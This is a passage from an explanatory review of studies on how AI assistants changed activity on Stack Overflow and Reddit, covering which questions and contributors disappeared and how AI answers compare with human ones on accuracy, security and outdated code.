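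Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so the data do not establish a rise but do rule out a fall larger than 3.4%. Another team, Gao and Hahn, had earlier reported a fall of 8.3% in 17 Reddit advice communities, using the same communities a year before as the comparison.

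AI-written posts might have hidden a fall in human posting. To check, Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25 through software that scores how machine-like a text is. They estimated that AI-written posts had grown by two to three percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. The difference would have had to be about five points to hide a fall of 8.3%. Some of their margins of error extend past five points, so a hidden fall of that size is unlikely but possible.

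They then ran the whole comparison again at 66 placebo dates, all before ChatGPT existed. They did the same for 29 communities that offer emotional support and six where people ask questions out of curiosity. Converted to percentages, the results relative to the hobby communities are:

| Type of community | At ChatGPT's release | Average of 66 placebo dates | Range of placebo results |
|---|---|---|---|
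| Informational | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12.5% to +9.7% |
| Emotional support | −1.8% | +11.0% | −17.1% to +27.4% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% | −24.8% to −10.2% |

Curiosity communities, such as one where people ask for explanations a five-year-old could follow, had been losing posts for at least five years before ChatGPT's release. Their posts fell by 18.3% after the release, almost exactly the earlier rate of decline, yet a standard significance test would strongly suggest that ChatGPT had an effect. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that this kind of drift is large enough to have produced any of the published estimates, in either direction.

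That conclusion goes too far for Stack Overflow. Among informational communities, which most resemble a technical forum, the largest false fall was 12.5%, less than the 14% and 25% that other studies found on Stack Overflow. Only the curiosity communities drifted fast enough to produce a false fall of 25%. The results for all 66 dates also come from Reddit, so they don't show whether Stack Overflow had been drifting away from the Russian, Chinese and mathematical forums.

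Suppose Stack Overflow had already been losing ground to those forums at 18% a year, as fast as the curiosity communities. In the 2024 study, the midpoints of the periods before and after ChatGPT's release are about 36 weeks apart, so this drift alone would have produced a fall of roughly 13%, which is most of the 15% average. But the weekly estimates went from zero at the release to 25% five months later, and the same drift would have produced only about 8% in that time. Allowing for steady drift also barely changed the study's average.

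Ibrahim and Zaki's stronger objection is that a comparison with other websites cannot remove the effect of something that happened only to Stack Overflow. The differences between programming languages are the best available answer.

Their own result is also limited evidence about technical communities, because only six of the 26 informational communities are technical: three about programming, and one each about Excel, building computers and technical support. Each community counts equally, so the average mostly reflects the other 20. If posts had fallen by 25% in the six technical communities and risen by 16% in the rest, the overall result would still have been a rise of about 5%. Leaving out one community at a time shifted the estimate enough to imply that at least one community had lost more than a third of its posts relative to the hobby group, and that another had gained about half.

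Ibrahim and Zaki confine their claims to Reddit. They suggest that Stack Overflow's stricter posting rules may lead people to ask an AI model instead when they are unsure whether a question is suitable, so the number of questions could fall on Stack Overflow but hold steady on Reddit. Their study is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not empty advice forums in general during its first six months, but little evidence about programming.

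It also does not support the social-ties explanation. If companionship protects a forum, the support communities should have held up better than the informational ones. The support communities had been gaining 11% a year on the hobby communities, but after the release they slipped by 2%, while the informational communities rose. At face value, this better fits the rival idea that people find it easier to confide in a machine that does not judge them. But the support communities' results varied so much between placebo dates that Ibrahim and Zaki draw no conclusion from the difference.

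### Google's AI summaries

An AI system can also lead people to a forum. Google's AI Overviews place a short AI-written summary above the ordinary search results, with links to the pages it draws on. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used adult Reddit communities as a comparison group, because Google keeps sexually explicit material out of these summaries but still lists it in ordinary results. They tracked 70,683 general Reddit communities and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, and compared them before and after 15 August 2024, when Google extended the summaries to six more countries.

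Daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in new posts. Communities built on opinions and personal experience gained about 18 comments a day, while those built on facts gained about 8. They explain the difference by arguing that a summary can state a fact in full, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like will still want to read the discussion.

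Much of the gain was short-lived. Google's worldwide release of AI Mode in August 2025 let people ask follow-up questions on the search page, and fewer of them then went on to join discussions on Reddit. By December, the extra gain in comments for experience-based communities had disappeared, and fact-based communities had lost over a third of theirs.

The estimate is uncertain, even though it draws on 61 million daily observations. In the researchers' sensitivity test, the rise in comments is no longer statistically significant if the two groups later drifted apart by more than 30% of the largest drift they showed beforehand. The placebo dates in the other Reddit study show that communities drift easily. Adult communities are also a questionable proxy for forums about cooking or Python.

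For technical questions, the main limit is that extra comments on existing posts are not new questions. Stack Overflow long restricted itself to questions with factual answers, so it resembles an encyclopaedia more than a discussion forum. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that AI Overviews cut visits to Wikipedia pages by about 15%.

### After the first six months

The estimates of how many questions Stack Overflow lost to ChatGPT all use data that end by May 2023. The largest estimate, 28%, is about 30,000 questions a month at the November 2022 level, but the monthly total has fallen by 108,000 since then. AI may well have caused most of the rest of the decline, but no study has yet shown this with a comparison group.

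Finding a comparison group unaffected by AI has become very hard. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had counts up to spring 2024 but chose not to extend their comparison past mid-2023. By then people in Russia and China had capable models of their own, and AI had become much better at mathematics, so the comparison forums were exposed to AI too. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, follow questions as late as 2025. They find that easy questions disappeared first, but they do not estimate how many programmers would have posted without AI.

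Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with a later period, 2024–25, and found that posts in the informational communities had risen by 24% relative to the hobby ones. They do not attribute the rise to AI assistants, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and launched its summaries that May, and either could have brought in new readers. Still, a rise of that size is hard to reconcile with a large delayed fall.

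Taking an assistant away can be more informative than releasing one, because everyone loses it on the same day, whereas people take up a new tool when it suits them. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. After ChatGPT returned, developers in Italy did 9.6% more of what the researchers call knowledge sharing: reviewing other people's code, reporting faults and joining project discussions.

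That is the opposite of the Stack Overflow results, but both may be right. A programmer who no longer needs to ask strangers about a loop may have more time to explain a fault to a library's maintainers, and anyone can read that explanation later. But the measure counts contributions regardless of whether they would help a later reader. Another study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, also found no significant overall effect on developers' output in the ban's first four days.

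Coding agents spread later, and the newest causal studies of them measure code changes. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's introduction of two agents in January 2026 and counts the code changes each engineer completed. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examines the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5, a leading coding model, which a US export-control order made unavailable to all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026. It compares developers who had been using Fable 5 with developers who never had, based on the share of their proposed changes that projects accepted.

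The same suspension is a poor test of whether programmers go back to asking other people when an assistant disappears. Weaker models remained available throughout, and Stack Overflow was receiving only about 40 to 60 questions a day that summer, so even a sizeable change in how Fable 5's users behaved would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

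## Which questions and contributors disappeared

If Stack Overflow had lost only beginners' exercises, the most useful part of its archive would still be growing. Han and colleagues find that easy questions about common subjects disappeared fastest. Their record of the change is the longest, running from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it.

### Sorting questions by difficulty

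The main part of the study covers questions tagged "python", the most common tag on Stack Overflow in those years. Four trained people first sorted 324 randomly chosen questions into basic, intermediate and advanced, following written rules from an earlier study. All four agreed on 124 of them. Han and colleagues used those 124 to check the judgements of a language model, Qwen3, which then classified 54,600 Python questions, 30 for each day of the five years.

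Before ChatGPT, about 33% of the questions were basic, 53% intermediate and 15% advanced. Three years after its release, about 7% were basic, 35% intermediate and 54% advanced. The later shares add up to only 96%, so they are approximate, and each week's figures come from just 210 questions. Classifying the questions with a second language model gave a similar pattern.

All four people agreed on only 38% of their questions, so the boundaries between levels are unclear. Checking the model against clear cases also gives little evidence of how well it classifies the others. A constant error would not produce a trend, but the error may have changed over time. If the model tends to label questions advanced when they are long or involve unfamiliar libraries, the share it labeled advanced would have risen as questions grew longer and new tools appeared. That could explain part of the 39-point rise,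 though probably not most of it.

Han and colleagues therefore also measured cyclomatic complexity, which requires no judgement. It counts the separate routes through a piece of code, starting at one and adding one for each loop or condition. The nested loop from the first section scores three, and adding an "if" inside it would make four. Average complexity in Python questions was stable in the year before ChatGPT and rose afterwards. Across the 13 languages with enough code to measure, average complexity ended about 4.9% above its earlier trend.

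That rise is small compared with the change in difficulty levels. The measure is also crude, because a very hard question about two programs blocking each other may contain no branches, while a question about one misspelt name in a long program scores highly. It supports the direction of the change but is weak evidence of its size.

### Hard questions fell too

The share of advanced questions can grow without people asking more of them. The table applies the Python shares to the total number of new Stack Overflow questions in November 2022 and December 2025. This is only a rough check, because other subjects may have a different mix.

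| Difficulty | Share before | Share after | Questions, November 2022 | Questions, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | 36,000 | 290 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | 57,800 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | 16,400 | 2,250 | −86% |

On these figures, people asked about 14,000 fewer advanced questions a month. The advanced share rose only because the other two groups shrank faster. Han and colleagues' claim that complex knowledge "persists" is true of its share of questions, but people added less of it.

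Even if all 969 questions asked in September 2026 had been advanced, there would still have been 94% fewer advanced questions than in November 2022.

Advanced questions account for only about 13% of the drop in the table, but they may account for much more of the loss to public knowledge, because the archive is less likely to already contain their answers.

### Common subjects lost the most

Han and colleagues expected AI to replace Stack Overflow most fully on subjects where models had plenty of training data. Measuring all the technical writing on the web is impractical, so they estimated each subject's training data from the number of Stack Overflow questions about it before ChatGPT. They compared the top 20% of subjects by that count, which they call data-rich, with the bottom 20%, which they call data-scarce.

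Software that groups questions by their wording found 50 topics among the Python questions. The ten largest, which include loops, text searching and extracting data from web pages, made up about 35% of questions at the start. The ten smallest, which include software testing and the database MongoDB, made up about 8%. After ChatGPT's release, the large topics' share fell and the small topics' share rose. Sorting questions by users' tags gave the same result.

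Some of this could happen without AI. Subjects chosen because they were popular in one period often look less popular in the next, and the rarest ones have little room to shrink. To check, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on data from 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift. That makes AI the likelier cause, but rare subjects can also grow because the technology is new. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface counts as data-scarce, and its share rose almost nineteenfold, from 0.008% to 0.150%. The main reason is surely that many more programmers had started using OpenAI's products, though a shortage of training data may also have made assistants worse at these questions.

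The study also concludes that the loss of easy questions occurred almost entirely in data-rich subjects, but its estimates leave room for doubt. Compared with the earlier trend, the weekly change in the share of basic questions was 0.13 percentage points lower under data-rich tags and 0.11 points lower under data-scarce ones. Only the data-rich estimate is statistically significant. But data-scarce tags make up about 0.2% of all tags that users attached, so the share of basic questions under them varies a lot from week to week, which makes a real fall hard to detect. Because the two estimates are close, easy questions may have been disappearing from data-scarce subjects almost as quickly.

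Extending the work to 30 programming languages and 2.27 million questions gives firmer support for the link with popularity. After three years, the number of questions was about 80% below the earlier trend. Questions generally fell faster for languages that had more of them before ChatGPT, and Python lost a larger share of its questions than Prolog or Fortran. Earlier popularity accounts for only about 23% of the variation between languages. Among the 13 languages with a complexity score, complexity also tended to rise more for the more popular ones, but this could be due to chance.

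New types of question also came to make up a larger share of posts. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders* describes a working paper in which Neha Sharma and Simin Li looked for question types that had not appeared on Stack Overflow before. Their share of posts rose by 8.6 percentage points within four months of ChatGPT's release and reached 40.9% by seven months. Many of these questions combined specialised fields. Posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%.

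A stricter definition of novelty gives much lower numbers. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* counts only questions with a tag that first appeared after ChatGPT's release. In the following year, such tags appeared on 3.3% of questions from people who had mostly written answers and 1.9% of questions from people who had mostly asked. Experienced answerers therefore also ask some of the site's most novel questions, and if they left, the archive would lose both those questions and the answers they write.

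### Whether experts or newcomers left

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that experts were abandoning Stack Overflow. TechRadar wrote in *Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival* that the best contributors were "leaving in droves". The reports were based on *When Effort Stops Signalling*, a working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland that followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months.

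The result in InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) is milder. Less established contributors tended to leave first. High-reputation users left at a rate that sped up after AI tools spread in 2022, and this gradually closed the gap between the two groups. The News International reported that the people leaving were disproportionately the most skilled, but that doesn't follow. If the monthly departure rate rose from 2% to 3% among experts and stayed at 5% among everyone else, the experts' departures would have accelerated while they remained the group more likely to stay. (These rates are invented. The university's announcement, reposted as The Daily Blog's *AI drives experts from online community*, gives none.)

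Ching attributes the departures to what he calls signal compression. When anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with AI, a good answer no longer shows that its author has spent years learning the subject, and experts lose a reason to write one. The idea is plausible, since people contribute partly for reputation and career benefits. But we cannot tell why experts left from a record of who stopped posting. They may have run out of interesting questions to answer or lost patience with the company. A better test would be whether experts left sooner in subjects where AI's answers looked most like their own.

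The study of seven Stack Exchange sites by Du and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. SmarterArticles reports the study's 2016 to 2025 figures for the share of newcomers still active a year after arriving.

| Sites | Before generative AI | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
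| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 26% |

Du and colleagues see a gradient, with the largest losses on sites whose knowledge is easiest to put into code that a user can check. The losses do shrink down the table when measured in percentage points, from 5.5 to 3.0 to 1.8. But in relative terms, Cooking and Travel lost slightly more newcomers than the three science sites, where AI should have been more useful.

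Newcomer retention still fell more on the two computing sites than on Cooking and Travel, where it fell by 26%. The same fall would have left the computing sites at 8.5%, but they dropped to 6.0%, which is 29% lower. That 29% difference is a better guide to AI's effect than the "nearly half" in the study's summary, though only if all four sites would otherwise have followed the same trend.

On the computing sites, the share of regulars (people with at least ten recorded interactions) who were still active a year later went from 57.7% to 54.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. But the number of regulars fell because too few newcomers replaced those who left. On the Data Science site, the connected core of people answering one another shrank from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024.

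Ching's and Du's results can both be true. Du's seven sites are all much smaller than Stack Overflow. Ching sorts people by reputation, which takes years of well-received answers to build, while ten interactions on a small site may take a month. Ching's study also covers 17 months, compared with a decade for Du's.

The choice of measure matters even more. Ching reports how fast people leave, and Du reports how many remain. The same figures from the computing sites can support either headline:

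| Computing sites | Newcomers | Regulars |
|---|---|---|
| Still active after a year | 11.5% → 6.0% | 57.7% → 54.1% |
| Relative change in staying | −48% | −6% |
| Gone after a year | 88.5% → 94.0% | 42.3% → 45.9% |
| Relative change in leaving | +6% | +9% |

The share of people who stayed fell by a far larger percentage among newcomers than among regulars. Departures rose by a larger percentage among regulars, because almost all newcomers had been leaving anyway. The change among regulars may be due to chance, but it matches the direction Ching found on Stack Overflow. Such a community loses experts somewhat faster than before and has far fewer people becoming experts to replace them.

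Evidence from the first months after ChatGPT's release is mixed on which users became less active on Stack Overflow. Burtch and colleagues found that activity fell mainly among newer users with fewer ties to the community. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) infers from this that the remaining posts come from more expert users on average. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar falls in activity among experienced and inexperienced users.

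*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* reports that the roles of frequent askers and frequent answerers shifted after ChatGPT's release. Both groups had at least ten posts in the year before the release, and at least 80% of those posts were questions for the askers or answers for the answerers. After the release, frequent answerers wrote fewer answers. Frequent askers asked fewer questions and, on average, answered more, which the paper suggests is because AI had given them the means to help others. Their answers also became more like ChatGPT's, and the people who asked the questions accepted a smaller share of them.

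Much of this pattern could come from how the groups were chosen. People picked because they almost only asked questions in one year will tend to ask less and answer more in the next, with or without ChatGPT. People picked for answering will tend to answer less. The selection year ended on the day ChatGPT was released, so this drift towards the average begins when any effect of AI would. Varying the selection thresholds in the paper doesn't separate the two.

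Frequent askers as a group answered fewer questions after the release. Multiplying the number of people who answered by the paper's averages gives about 16,000 answers in the year before the release and 9,100 in the year after. Of those who answered at least one question in either year, 4,506 stopped after the release, 611 started and 2,802 continued. The average number of answers per person who answered rose, partly because many who had answered only once or twice stopped.

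### From asking to answering

Newcomers to a technical community usually start with simple, low-risk tasks and pick up its vocabulary and rules as they go, which *Ten simple rules for helping newcomers become contributors to open projects* calls "legitimate peripheral participation". On Stack Overflow, asking an easy question served this purpose. A beginner who asked about loops would see how other people edited the question, what they asked for in the comments and which answer won the most votes. On a later visit, the beginner might notice a question they could answer.

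An experiment just before ChatGPT's release shows that being helped can lead people to help others. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) anonymously upvoted randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022. They compared the people who had asked those questions with people whose questions they had not upvoted. The final sample was 22,856 people, each with one question.

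Within four weeks, 18.4% of askers who received the extra vote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of those who did not, a relative increase of 12.9%. The effect on answering was still significant after twelve weeks, while a smaller effect on asking further questions had faded. A second upvote made no difference.

The vote worked partly by showing the question to more people, which made an answer more likely. Wachs and colleagues estimate that getting an answer accounted for a substantial part of the later willingness to help. They suggest that help from another person changes behaviour for longer than an upvote does.

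One notable weakness of the experiment is that users and moderators deleted about a fifth of the questions before the follow-up, and the final sample lost more of the untreated questions than of those with two extra votes. Wachs and colleagues tested how much this could have biased the result, and the effect remained even in their worst case. More than two-thirds of the askers had posted before and some already answered regularly, so the 16.3% is not the rate at which beginners became contributors. However, first-time posters responded to the upvote as strongly as everyone else.

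Fewer people can now move from asking to answering, simply because so few ask. If every question came from a different person and 16.3% of askers still went on to answer one, about 17,800 people who asked in November 2022 would have done so, compared with about 160 in September 2026. This assumes that today's askers are as likely to return as those of 2022, but Du's figures from the computing sites suggest that new askers are less likely to.

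Han's results point to a further obstacle. Beginners who want to help by answering questions now find very few easy ones to practise on. By the rough calculation above, the whole site received about 290 basic questions in December 2025, or about nine a day across every language and tool.

Even before generative AI, however, nearly nine in ten newcomers to the computing sites Du studied left within a year. Some people who now ask an assistant would once have posted a single question, had it closed and never come back, so little has been lost in their case except the question.

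Others may be learning to contribute elsewhere. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers in Italy shared more knowledge on GitHub when ChatGPT returned after the four-week ban. People who join an open-source project still read other people's code and get comments on their own, which teaches many of the same habits. But the Italian result measures developers' total contributions, so it doesn't show whether beginners were among the contributors.

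Averick (2026), in *What We're No Longer Seeing*, describes how AI assistants can hide newcomers from the maintainers of an open-source project. Averick works on stdlib, an open-source library for numerical computing in JavaScript, whose team held more than a hundred interviews with users, contributors and maintainers over seven weeks. The maintainers had relied on newcomers' visible difficulties, such as a confused question about setting up the software, to notice who was trying to join and might need a welcome. Assistants now clear up much of that confusion in private, so newcomers get started sooner, but the maintainers may never learn about them.

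## Tests of AI and human answers to the same questions

Researchers test AI assistants by giving them technical questions that already have accepted human answers and comparing the assistants' answers with those. Graders check whether each AI answer is correct and covers everything the asker wanted. Many studies also measure length and tone, because people may give up on a rambling or brusque answer even if it is correct.

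### ChatGPT's answers in 2023

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 Stack Overflow questions. The researchers chose similar numbers of popular, average and rarely viewed questions, and similar numbers from before and after ChatGPT's release. They pasted each question into a new chat, checked the reply against the accepted answer, official documentation and other sources, and marked errors sentence by sentence. The labelling took about 216 hours.

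ChatGPT made at least one error in 52% of its answers. About 77% contained repeated, irrelevant or unnecessary material, and 35% were incomplete. Its answers were on average 25% longer than the accepted human answers.

In just over half of the wrong answers, ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For example, one asker's web page was not showing the area for uploading a file. ChatGPT wrote about file paths and locating the file on the computer, while the accepted answer added a missing label to the page's code. When ChatGPT's code was wrong, the cause was faulty logic in 48% of cases and a misused or invented function in 39%. Syntax errors, which are the easiest to catch because the program usually will not run, were the cause in only 2%.

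ChatGPT did better on questions that its training data probably covered more thoroughly. Its answers were wrong for 45% of the most viewed questions and 58% of the least viewed. They were wrong for 47% of questions posted before its release and 58% of those posted after.

ChatGPT's 52% error rate has no human equivalent. Nobody graded the accepted human answers in the same way, because they were part of the standard for judging ChatGPT. The standard was also strict enough that a single wrong term made a whole answer count as incorrect, so some of the 52% marked incorrect might still have solved the asker's problem.

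### When people prefer a wrong answer

Kabir and colleagues also showed pairs of answers to 12 programmers, 11 of them students, without saying which came from ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes and could run code or search the web, but could not look for the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's, and preferred them in 65% of comparisons. In the other 35%, they preferred ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong 77% of the time. They failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers as wrong.

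In interviews, seven participants said that clear, thorough explanations made wrong answers seem right. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one said the answer seemed to be trying to teach.

ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. The actual share was 77%, but with 56 comparisons in total, the difference is about 15 wrong choices instead of 12. This is too small to show that people are drawn to wrong answers, but the result does suggest that participants who chose ChatGPT's answer were not choosing it for its accuracy, even though they had the means to check it.

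The study also removed the votes and comments that help readers judge a human answer on the real page.

ChatGPT's answers and the human answers differed less in tone than Stack Overflow's reputation for hostility would suggest. Kabir and colleagues used sentiment-detection software on another 2,000 pairs of answers. It rated 85% of ChatGPT's answers and 73% of the human ones as positive, and only 1% of the human ones as negative. If people find the site hostile, the cause is more likely to be comments, downvotes and closed questions than the answers.

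### How graders and yardsticks change the score

Hasan and colleagues got a much better result with text-davinci-003, an earlier model of the same generation as ChatGPT. They checked 200 of its answers about Python and JavaScript by hand, and 71 to 75% were correct. Its answers were 66% shorter than the human ones, whereas Kabir and colleagues found ChatGPT's to be longer. The model's style was different from ChatGPT's, and the team used only questions whose accepted answers contained code. One researcher did all the grading, so it is unknown how often another grader would have disagreed.

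Kabir and colleagues measured how well their two graders agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders started at 0.45 and reached 0.83 after rewriting their rules and discussing the disputed cases. Even trained graders working from shared instructions can therefore disagree a good deal about what is wrong with an answer.

Da Silva and colleagues used software instead of human graders to measure how similar in meaning each model's answer was to the accepted one. On 768 questions, GPT-3.5's answers were closer to the accepted ones than those of Meta's LLaMA-2, and both models had more trouble with questions about frameworks and libraries. But similarity is a poor measure of correctness. In Kabir's sample, 78% of ChatGPT's answers differed from the accepted answer in some way and 52% were wrong, so at least 26% were different but correct.

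The accepted answer isn't always the best one. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human evaluators read the answers to 220 questions and picked the best. Their choice matched the accepted answer only 66% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be the evaluators' mistakes, since they saw only the text, while the asker could try the code in a real project. Still, a test that grades models against accepted answers may mark a model down for giving a better one.

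Testing a model on questions from after its training cutoff, as Hasan and colleagues did, makes it unlikely that the model has already seen the answers. But newer questions also involve newer software, and the questions people still post have become harder since ChatGPT's release. A model's lower score on them could reflect any of these differences.

### How newer models compare

No published study appears to have repeated Kabir's sentence-by-sentence grading with a current model. The closest is *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024), which used 925 questions from January 2018 to September 2023 and a smaller set of later ones. Each question had an accepted answer with at least one upvote. A language model compared each AI answer with the accepted one and judged whether the asker could proceed without more help.

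| Model | Acceptable answers, older questions | Acceptable answers, newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 74.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.0% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% |

GPT-3.5's score on the older questions is close to the 48% of ChatGPT answers in which Kabir and colleagues found no errors, although the two teams used different standards. On those older questions, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 46% with GPT-3.5 to under 5% with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The 52% error rate that Kabir and colleagues found is therefore badly out of date for today's assistants.

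The highest scores may be inflated, however. When Shah and colleagues compared their model graders with human experts on 136 answers, the best grader agreed with the experts 84.4% of the time. If its mistakes were mostly rejections of good answers, even a perfect model would be unlikely to score 95%, so the grader probably erred more often by accepting answers that an expert would reject. The researchers also left out questions with images or links and questions that nobody had answered well, which are likely to be harder for a model too.

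*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) scored answers from both educators and models on a scale from 0 to 5. Educators working under time pressure averaged 2.92, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.335, so a current model can answer beginners' questions better than a busy teacher. Models sometimes give away the solution to an exercise or add inaccurate detail, according to the paper. The comparison with educators applies less to Stack Overflow, where several volunteers may answer and each chooses questions they know something about.

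Other recent tests use harder questions but have no human answers for comparison. Bryn Mawr College's *A Benchmark for AI Coding Assistants* describes 15 questions based on code review comments from real projects. The researchers wrote a marking guide for each question, rather than relying on an accepted answer, and used the guides to grade 20 models.

Most of these tests also allow only one reply. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the task description left out part of what the program should do, and GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and a DeepSeek model all guessed wrong. On Stack Overflow, someone would probably have posted a comment asking for the missing detail. An assistant can ask too, but it can't use the answer if the test grades its first reply.

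Tests that allow only one reply also understate what coding agents can do. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4, an early-2026 model, completed 50.5% of the tasks with a basic command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's own agent software. A smaller version of the model went from 38.3% to 50.7%. Better tools can therefore make the same model much more useful, and StackEval did not let its models run any code.

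### Security flaws

Code that works can still be unsafe. *Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) compared 108 pieces of Java code from Stack Overflow answers with the code GPT-3.5 wrote for the same security questions. A scanner for known weaknesses found 302 flaws in the human code and 248 in the AI code.

The totals make the difference look clearer than it is. The scanner found at least one flaw in 83 of the human pieces and 87 of the AI ones. When Hamer and colleagues compared the code pair by pair, the difference in the number of flaws could have been due to chance. The original dataset also dated from 2008 to 2017, so some of the human code may have followed advice that was acceptable at the time.

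Only 25% of the distinct flaws appeared in both sources. GPT-3.5 more often wrote passwords or encryption keys directly into the program (36 cases, compared with 20 in the human code), while only the human code misused random number generators in a way that made their output easier to predict (16 cases). Someone who checks one source against the other may therefore catch flaws they would miss by using only one.

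An answer can also fail to mention a security flaw in the asker's code. One Stack Overflow user wanted to remove stray characters from a list of web addresses, using a program that also switched off the check that a website is genuine. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the missing check. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and reports the results of testing the models on 300 questions containing unsafe code. The models warned about the unsafe code in 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

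Sajadi and colleagues chose half of the questions because someone on Stack Overflow had pointed out the flaw and the other half because nobody had, so the study cannot estimate how often people notice flaws or show that they do better than the models. The models' warnings usually covered the cause, the possible attack and the fix more fully than the human replies did. Adding a short request to address security problems also helped in a trial on 50 questions, but an asker has to know to include it.

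Research using newer models has not settled the matter. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, reviewed comparisons of human and AI code and found that they contradict one another. Egli and Balebako attribute much of the disagreement to unfair study designs. One study of more than 500,000 pieces of code gave the models descriptions taken from the finished human code, so the models and the humans had different tasks. Another used the same instructions for both, but one person wrote all the human code.

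### Outdated code

A correct answer can become wrong when the software changes. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers studied were probably already out of date when posted. Users had updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers.

AI models have a similar problem because much of their training data describes old versions. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often models use deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers have marked for replacement. These often still work but may be removed in a later release. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions 25 to 38% of the time. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) reports 37.4% for GPT-3.5, probably from the same study. In another test, the leading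 models succeeded on only 48 to 51% of tasks that required code for a particular version of a library.

These percentages can't be compared with the Stack Overflow ones because the AI studies count functions or completed tasks, while the Stack Overflow study starts with answers already known to be obsolete. None of these studies counts outdated code in human and AI answers to the same questions.

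When a chatbot gives ten-year-old advice, its reply lacks the old date and critical comments that can warn readers of a Stack Overflow answer. Giving the model current documentation should help, but *When LLMs Lag Behind* notes that a model may not follow a document that conflicts with its training. A coding agent can catch some outdated advice by running the code, because a missing function causes an error and a deprecated one often produces a warning.

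AI could also help keep the archive of human answers up to date. *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites Stack Overflow answers to address problems raised in the comments. Its improvements were close to those made by human editors, but it depends on people to notice the problems and comment on them.

### Trials of people solving tasks

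A good answer doesn't guarantee that a programmer will finish sooner, so some researchers have timed people randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. In the best-known early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers were asked to build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, finished 55.8% faster. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, the companies behind Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) tested 96 Google engineers on a more complex task and also found that AI saved significant time.

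AI tools can slow down people who already know the work well. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, which Egli and Balebako summarise, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools. The trial used tools that are now old, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

Results are also mixed on whether assistants improve the code people write. Egli and Balebako describe a trial by Sandoval and colleagues in which novices with an assistant wrote code that worked slightly better and was no less secure. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code. According to Sajadi and colleagues, Perry's participants were also more confident that their code was secure. Like the programmers who preferred ChatGPT's wrong answers, they may have seen no need to check a convincing reply.

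### What people learn

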